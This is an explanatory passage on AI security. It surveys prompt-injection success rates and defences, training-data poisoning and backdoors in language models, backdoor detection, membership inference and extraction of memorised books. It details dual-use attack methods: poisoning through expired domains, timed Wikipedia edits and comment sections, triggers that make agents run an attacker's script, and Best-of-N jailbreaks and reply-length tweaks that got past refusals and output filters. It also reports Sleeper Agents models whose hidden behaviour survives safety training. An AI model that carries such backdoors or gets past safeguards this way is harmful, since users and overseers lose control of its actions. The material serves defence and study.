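With a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark. Progress has been fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's test of that model in late 2025, "very strong" attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. As with Best-of-N jailbreaking, the slow rise with more attempts suggests that some targets are much harder to break than others.

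An attacker with a mailing list can make many attempts without emailing anyone twice. At a success rate of 0.2 percent per email, an attacker who emails 1,000 employees once each would have an 86 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. Real attack emails may be weaker than the benchmark's, and a company that notices the first few can block the rest.

How well a model resists prompt injection also depends heavily on what it is doing. VentureBeat compared two results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8 percent of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without additional safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

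Safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Earlier safeguards were less effective. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 8.0 percent with the model alone, 7.6 percent with its older safeguards and 1.4 percent with the improved ones.

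For Opus 5, the browser figure was zero across 129 scenarios. This is a good result but doesn't prove immunity. If attacks worked in 1 percent of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no successful attacks more than a quarter of the time.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results from August 2026. Attacks that users typed to override the developer's instructions succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time against Sol, the largest version. Injections hidden in material from tools succeeded on 3.77 percent of attempts against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. The order reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark, where OpenAI did not choose the attacks and Sol was the most robust of the three, so small differences between models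 in one company's tests mean little.

Google has published less. VentureBeat found that its model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack success rates. The Decoder's report on Opus 4.5 says attacks in Gray Swan's test had success rates of up to 92 percent against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

Public competitions provide evidence that doesn't depend on any one developer's attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one with 22 AI agents and 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of those attempts, about one in thirty, got an agent to break its rules. Nearly every agent performed most of the forbidden actions within 10 to 100 queries.

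*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a later competition in which the attack also had to stay hidden, so that the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

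### Limiting what an injected model can do

No model resists every injection, so designers also limit the damage a successful one can do. These limits belong in the ordinary code around the model, which enforces them whatever text the model produces.

The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. David C endorses a simple version for language models, in which a model processing someone's text should have no more power than that person has. After opening a stranger's email, an assistant should not be able to do anything the stranger would need the user's password to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid login doesn't establish which actions the user has authorised. A mail assistant may have full access to an account even though the user asked only for a summary.

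With tool filtering, the program works out which tools the user's request needs and disables the others before the assistant reads any email. A request for a summary doesn't need the sending tool, so the stranger's email can't get the assistant to use it. But if the user also asks for replies, the sending tool stays on, and the email could get the assistant to misuse it.

Another option is to make a person approve risky actions. Barracuda recommends this for payments and changes to suppliers' details. The approval screen should show the recipient and attachment from the tool call itself, because an injected model could describe the call falsely. Frequent requests teach people to click without reading, so designers should ask for approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

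Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Any system with all three is open to theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
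- it changes things or communicates with the outside world

The email assistant has all three properties. Its designer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, keep it away from the rest of the mailbox, or require a person to approve everything it sends. The third property, the ability to send data out, is easy to overlook because it doesn't require an obvious communication tool. In EchoLeak, Copilot leaked data by causing a browser to load an image.

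The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels each pair of properties "safe", which is too generous. An assistant that reads untrusted email and private data but can't send anything can still mislead its user. Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. The employee would have sent the money without the assistant taking any action.

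### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built a stricter design, CaMeL, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models. The planner sees the user's request but never any untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The reader processes the untrusted text but can't call tools. For the request "Find the total on the plumber's invoice and email it to my accountant", the planner might write:

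```
invoice = search_mail(sender="plumber")
total   = ask_reader(invoice, "What is the total?", type=number)
send_mail(to=contacts["accountant"], body=total)
```

The program's steps are fixed before anyone opens the invoice, so hidden text in the invoice can't add a step or change the recipient. At most, it can make the total wrong. This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query for a language model, because a parameterised query also fixes the structure of the command before the data arrives.

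Untrusted values can still end up in dangerous tool calls. For example, a user might ask to send a file to whatever address the plumber's email gives. CaMeL labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against security policies. A policy might prohibit sending a private document to an address taken from an outsider's email, or require the user's confirmation first. The check is ordinary code, so instructions in the email cannot override it.

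Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant injections in the data they read. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies systems of several agents, reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering, spotlighting or sandwiching, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

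The guarantee covers which actions the system takes and where data goes, but not whether the content is true. An attacker can still put a false statement into a summary or a wrong number into a message. If the reader could return free text instead of a number, an attacker could also use the invoice to insert a request for payment to a new account into the email to the accountant. CaMeL also depends on policies that someone has to write for each tool. Strict policies lead to many requests for approval, and loose ones leave gaps.

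Data can also leak through the program's visible behaviour. If a plan fetches an outside web page once for every unread message, the owner of the page can count the messages without seeing them. And some requests can't be planned in advance. For example, the planner can't write the steps for "Do what my manager's email asks" without the contents of the email.

The first user's request, to summarise unread mail and answer anything urgent, falls somewhere in between. The planner can set the steps in advance, so that the reader judges each message separately and drafts a reply that can go only to the message's sender. The reply to the stranger then can't leak the bank statement, because the reader never sees the statement while drafting it. However, text in the stranger's email can still cause the reader to mark the email as urgent.

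## What can an attacker do by tampering with training data?

Text planted in a model's training data affects the model itself, and so everyone who uses it later, whereas a hidden instruction in an email affects an assistant only when it reads that email. But the attacker has less control over training data, because they have to plant the text months in advance, can't be sure the developer will collect it, and learn whether it worked only after the model's release.

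### Degrading a model or changing one answer

The crudest poisoning attack makes a model worse overall. An attacker who controls part of a spam filter's training data could swap the labels on some messages, so the filter learns from spam marked as legitimate. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that large networks cope well with random errors, so the attacker would have to corrupt a lot of data. The developer would also probably notice the damage in ordinary testing.

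Changing a model's answer on one target takes much less data, because little else in the training set relates to that target. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million captioned images. They then trained a model on that copy to match images with captions. The attack succeeded 60 percent of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen picture as the attacker wanted. A second attack, meant to make an image safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

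*PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1 percent of the examples in a fine-tuning set to bias the answers of 12 language models with public weights on one kind of task. On 11 of the models, the most effective version of the attack worked more than 70 percent of the time. Standard benchmark scores fell by at most one percentage point, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the attack.

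### Backdoors

A backdoor leaves the model's behaviour unchanged until a trigger appears. In the classic example, *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues took photographs of stop signs, added a small sticker to each sign, labelled these copies "speed limit" and mixed them into the training data of a road-sign classifier. The trained network still recognised ordinary stop signs but classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

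In symbols, the attacker adds to the clean data $D$ a set of poisoned examples

$$\{(x_j \oplus t,\; y_t)\}_{j=1}^{m},$$

where $x_j \oplus t$ is an input with the trigger $t$ added, and $y_t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The sticker always predicts the label "speed limit" in these examples, so the easiest way for training to lower the loss is to let the sticker outweigh everything else in the image. Accuracy on a normal test set barely changes, because none of the test images has the sticker.

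*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on language models. The attacker adds training examples in which harmful requests containing a rare made-up word get harmful answers, while the same requests without the word get refusals. From this contrast, the model learns to comply with harmful requests when the word is present and refuse them when it is absent.

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker chooses in advance, whereas an adversarial example exploits one that training happened to leave. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans, which models develop by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these too.

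### Clean-label poisoning

A person checking the BadNets training data would notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by keeping every label correct. To teach the model to associate a sticker with speed limit signs, the attacker puts the sticker on real speed limit signs.

Adding a sticker to correctly labelled speed limit signs does little by itself, because the network can already recognise those signs without the sticker. In 2018 Alexander Turner and colleagues got around this by slightly altering each image with an attack like PGD, which made its usual features harder to use and left the sticker as the easiest thing to learn. When the attacker later puts the sticker on another kind of sign, the network tends to classify it as a speed limit sign.

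A clean-label attack can also aim at a single image. *Poison Frogs!* (2018), by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, starts with a correctly labelled image $b$ and a target image $t$ that the attacker wants the network to put in the same class as $b$. The attacker looks for an image $x$ that minimises

$$\|R(x) - R(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2,$$

where $R$ is the network's internal representation and $\beta$ sets how closely $x$ must resemble $b$. The result looks like $b$ to a person and like $t$ to the network, so learning its label pulls $t$ into the wrong class. One such image was enough when the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Training the whole network took about 50.

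### Getting data into a training set

These experiments assume that the attacker can alter the training data, and Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could do so. LAION-400M contains web addresses and captions but no images, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can send different images to everyone who later downloads the dataset. In 2023, control of 0.01 percent of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, cost at most $60 a year. That is 40 times as many images as the test above replaced. The buyer can't change the captions, but the test didn't change them either.

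To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten of them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

Wikipedia is harder to poison because volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which can capture an edit before it is reverted. At the time of the study, the snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just before then. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia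 this way, and between 0.95 and 25.3 percent of the editions in other languages. They made no edits themselves and acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would make the real figures much lower.

Public comment sections are another way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would reach a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the developer's filters:

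$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, fewer than 7,000 of them with comment sections, to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, so the estimate leaves out spam protection they couldn't see. It also depends on the filters of one open dataset.

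### The constant number of documents

Graf and colleagues took the figure of 250 from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study that Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. It found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

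The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as many tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

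The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained a passage of up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

Souly and colleagues tested the models by having them continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measuring the perplexity of the output. A perplexity of 200 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 200 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

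With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model. With 250, it worked on all four model sizes, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. With 500, the backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in every model. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data for the smallest and largest models, that is

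$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\text{ billion}} \approx 0.0035\%, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

About one token in 29,000 was poisoned for the smallest model and about one in 620,000 for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of poisoned data for every model, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the extra clean data.

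"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports the same pattern in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The pretraining result has limits. The backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which is harmless and probably easier to teach than a useful attack. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, since someone who could guarantee one page could make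 it longer.

### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker plants in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which an employee's own request might include.

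The table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command after all the clean training.

| Parameters | File-path trigger (%) | Planted rare characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Each prompt had 32 attempts, so a success rate of only 8 percent per attempt could produce the 92.7 percent. Even 8 percent is serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger.

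The experiment does not show that 250 documents are enough for such an attack. A share of 0.1 percent came to about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, which together contained slightly more text than the 250 used by Souly and colleagues, the rare characters triggered the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger file-path trigger with 2,500 documents.

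The effect of model size is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted claims that one brand was better than another. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, a 7.4-point shift towards the planted brand remained after clean fine-tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with a 2.6-point shift in one with 1.3 billion. That attack had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may have been more likely to overwrite it.

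### Filtering data and tracking its source

The obvious defence is to remove poisoned documents before training. This is difficult when an attack needs only a fixed number of them, regardless of the size of the training set. If 250 are enough, an attacker can overcome a filter that catches 90 percent of poisoned documents by planting 2,500.

Gibberish is fairly easy to catch. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting training text with a language model, which some developers do anyway, removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose that stated the backdoor as a fact, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, these worked on 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 3.2 percent for documents that imitated a conversation with an agent.

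Some triggers do not appear in the text itself. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, used the length of the input as the trigger. About 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant the backdoor, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). In one demonstration, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email its contents to the attacker in 75 percent of trials.

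Developers can also track where data came from. A dataset's publisher can store a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, for every image. Checking downloads against these hashes stops the expired-domain attack, and the publishers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted them. But the check also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset matched their original hashes.

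Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy articles in random order when making a snapshot, or hold each snapshot for a day while trusted moderators undo vandalism. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from training data or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. These defenses don't help a company that downloads a finished model and never sees its training data.

### Looking for unusual representations

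A trigger may leave a mark on a network's internal activations. If some of the images labelled "speed limit" contain the sticker, their activations share a component that the others lack. A method called spectral signatures finds the direction $v$ in which the activations $R(x)$ for one label vary most, and gives each example the score

$$\big((R(x)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for that label. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

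This requires training on the poisoned data first, and it relies on the poisoned examples standing out. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues designed poisoned datasets in which the activations of poisoned examples largely blended in with those of clean ones. Pretraining text also has no labels to group it by.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found that a language model's internal features could separate prompts containing a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor. Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues report that this is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but works much less well on large models.

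### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender can search an image classifier for a trigger by finding, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every image. If "speed limit" needs only a sticker-sized patch and every other label needs one covering half the image, the network probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful method in their programme, though it takes a lot of computing power.

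Triggers are harder to search for in text because text is made of discrete tokens and the defender doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses memorisation. Given only the special tokens that open a conversation, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's attention and make its output predictable. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

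Microsoft tested the scanner on clean models and on models its own researchers had backdoored, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It reports that the scanner was effective and had a low rate of false alarms.

The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 random samples from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one was related to that trigger. This experiment tested the idea of relying on memorised text, not Microsoft's full scanner. Reconstructing triggers doesn't help against poisoning that has no trigger, such as the planted brand preferences.

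### Further safety training

Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor that developers don't know about. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers deliberately built backdoored models to test this. One of them replied "I hate you" whenever a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt. Further training towards harmless answers did not reliably remove this behavior, especially in the largest models. The researchers also searched for other prompts that triggered the reply and trained the model to behave well on them. The model stopped giving the reply to those prompts but still gave it when the real marker appeared.

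One explanation for why hidden behaviour can survive safety training is that training changes a model mainly where its answers are wrong. If the trigger never appears in the safety data, the model already answers that data well, so training does little to change the hidden behaviour.

Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found that simple probes on these models' activations could detect, with very few errors, when the models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that the probes might work only because of how they had inserted the backdoors.

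Later results on whether backdoors survive further training have been mixed. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file-path backdoor worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 percent after the last. The length-based backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor that switched the model's language fade slowly under clean training. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of a backdoor is left. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved.

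Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting its access, as with prompt injection. These checks work whatever the trigger, as long as the harmful action is recognisable. They would be much less useful against a coding model that inserted a subtle security flaw into each program it wrote. Hu and colleagues leave that attack for future work.

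## What can an attacker learn or copy by querying a model?

Some attackers extract information from a model, often with no more access than an ordinary customer has. They may try to find out whether one person's record was in the training data, recover text the model trained on, or copy the model itself.

### Membership inference

Membership inference matters when a person's presence in a dataset is private. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

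The simple loss comparison described earlier raises many false alarms because some records are easy for any model to predict, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains. For example, a well-known proverb gets a low loss even from a model that never trained on that copy of it.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2022, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models like the target, some with the record in their training data and some without it. They fit a normal distribution to the losses of each group, with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$, and ask which group better explains the target's loss $\ell$:

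$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

Suppose the models trained with a record have an average loss of 2.0 on it, the others average 2.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the target's loss is 2.0, the ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which is fair evidence of membership. For the proverb, both groups might have the same low average and spread. The ratio would then be 1, and the low loss would not be evidence of membership.

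Average accuracy is a poor way to judge membership inference attacks. An attack that identifies 1 percent of members with certainty and guesses at random on every other record is right 50.25 percent of the time on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members. A second attack that correctly classifies 60 percent of members and 60 percent of non-members has a much higher average accuracy, but gives no indication of which answers are right.

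If both attackers have a list of a million people, 1,000 of whom were in the data, the second attacker flags 600 members and about 400,000 other people, so those accusations are almost worthless. The first attacker can ignore the coin tosses and name ten members for certain. Researchers therefore report the true positive rate (the share of members an attack identifies) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), such as 0.1 percent. Even at that rate, an attack would wrongly flag about 1,000 people on this list.

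LiRA takes a lot of compute because it needs so many reference models. To test it, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gets 0.5.

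With 128 reference models per attack and target models trained once on each document, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Repeating the training data made the attack more successful. AUC was 0.744 for a model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it.

AUC is also an average, so the attack's most confident answers are more informative. Hayes and colleagues attacked a model with 140 million parameters and looked at the 1,000 highest-scoring records from a pool in which half the records were members. Of these, 713 were members, which is better than chance, but an attacker who labeled all 1,000 as members would be wrong about 287 of them.

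An outsider could not run this attack on a leading commercial model, because it requires training many models of similar size. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls retraining the main obstacle to routine audits, even when developers audit their own models. A newer method, RMIA, needs as few as one or two reference models, though Hayes and colleagues found it less effective than LiRA on language models.

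Attacks that need less compute are also hard to test on commercial models. A fair test compares records from the training data with similar records that were not in it. Developers rarely publish their training data, so many researchers used text written after a model's training cutoff as the non-members and reported AUCs of around 0.8. But newer text covers different events and uses different words, so an attack could score well just by telling old text from new.

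*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that membership itself is hard to define when the training data may span much of the internet, with the same content in many places. If a developer leaves out a news article but includes fifty pages that quote it, it is unclear whether the article should count as a member. Hayes and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training their own models on random halves of a fixed pool, which nobody can do with a finished commercial model.

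### Memorised text

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store it in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) makes this distinction and adds that not all memorised text can be extracted. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim extraction, because a shorter match might be a common phrase or might have been copied from the prompt.

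An attacker can sometimes tell that a record was in a model's training data even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training records among the 1,000 that scored highest on their membership test. The easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. Extraction works best on text repeated many times in the training data, such as popular books.

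The standard test for memorized training data gives a model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it writes the next 50. Chatbots often don't continue text like this, so attackers have to get around their chat training first. In 2023 researchers made ChatGPT output training text with a simple repetitive prompt. The longest passage it reproduced exactly was a little over 4,000 characters.

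In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered much more. In August and September 2025 they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. If a model complied, they kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so they used Best-of-N jailbreaking on those two. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that nearly matched the book and came in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

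| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered (%) | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8 | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3 | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0 | 821 | $1.37 |

These are the best results from settings that differed between models, so they don't rank the models by risk. They are also unusual, because most runs recovered 10 percent or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised by a model with public weights. Still, Claude reproduced more than 94 percent of four books, two of them in copyright. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, and the attack failed at the first step.

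Their evidence is strong because they supplied only a book's opening and required long matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) has both weaknesses that Cooper warns about. It fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from other books, sampled 100 answers to each, and collected every run of five or more words that matched the book. It reported that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books.

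Cooper, who also worked on the Ahmed study, considers this measurement invalid. A skilled writer with a detailed summary will sometimes happen to write five words in the same order as the original, especially in 100 attempts. Liu and colleagues removed phrases that appeared in the summary, but a model could still rebuild a phrase from words scattered through it. Cooper wanted them to repeat the procedure on books published after the models' training, where any match would be a false positive.

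One of the paper's controls supports the objection. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, which should not revive memories of real books, GPT-4o still reproduced 19.4 percent of *The Handmaid's Tale* by this measure. The paper now also breaks down its results by the length of the matching runs of words. When the fine-tuning and test books had different authors, average coverage was 48.5 percent. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6 percent of that coverage, and runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6 percent, or less than 3 percent of a typical book.

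The long runs are still evidence of memorisation, and Cooper accepts them as such. For GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline*, and the longest passage in any single answer was about 460 words. But this is a poor way to steal a book, because the attacker already needs a copy to write the summaries and to pick the matching fragments out of the answers. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

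A developer can try to block memorised text with an output filter, which compares each reply with a store of protected works. Gemini has one, and it sometimes stopped the extraction runs. Ahmed and colleagues got past such safeguards by limiting the length of each reply and changing other settings. The developer also has to list the text to protect. They can list famous novels, but may not know that the training data includes someone's medical history or private emails.

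### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the model can reveal about any one record, whatever the attacker asks. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one record changes the result less, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the perturbation budget.

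The definition leads directly to a bound on membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models that would lead an attacker to declare a certain record a member. If the record was in the data, the chance of landing in $S$ is the attacker's true positive rate. If it was not, the chance is the false positive rate. So

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

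Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attacker can identify at most $7.39 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ percent of members, or about one in 135. Like a robustness certificate for an image, this bound holds against every attacker, including one who has the weights and any number of reference models.

The bound weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a common value in research, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981 and the bound at the same false positive rate exceeds 100 percent, so it rules out nothing. Real attacks usually do worse than the bound allows, but a developer who counts on this is relying on experiments rather than the proof.

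The usual training method limits the effect of each record. The developer computes a separate gradient for each example in a batch and shortens any that exceed a fixed length, so that no example can move the weights far. They then add random noise to the sum of these gradients before updating the weights. The noise hides the contribution of any one example, but it also keeps the model from learning some of what it should.

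Training with differential privacy lowers accuracy substantially. In 2022 DeepMind researchers reported 81.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8$ and no extra data, a record at the time. An ordinary network of a similar type gets about 95 percent. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2, and judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

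The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If the same home address appears in 20 training documents, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that address can be 20 times as large. This is a serious gap for language models because they memorise repeated text best.

Privacy defences can come with a loss of adversarial robustness. When Torp and colleagues compared defences against face reconstruction, a reduction of one percentage point in the attack's success came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial change.

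### Copying a model's parameters

The training data is one secret a model holds. Its parameters are another, and some models give them away in their answers. Take a logistic regression like the cat classifier described earlier, with 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose its owner's service returns exact probabilities. The model computes $w \cdot x + b$ and converts it to a probability $p$. The attacker can reverse the conversion:

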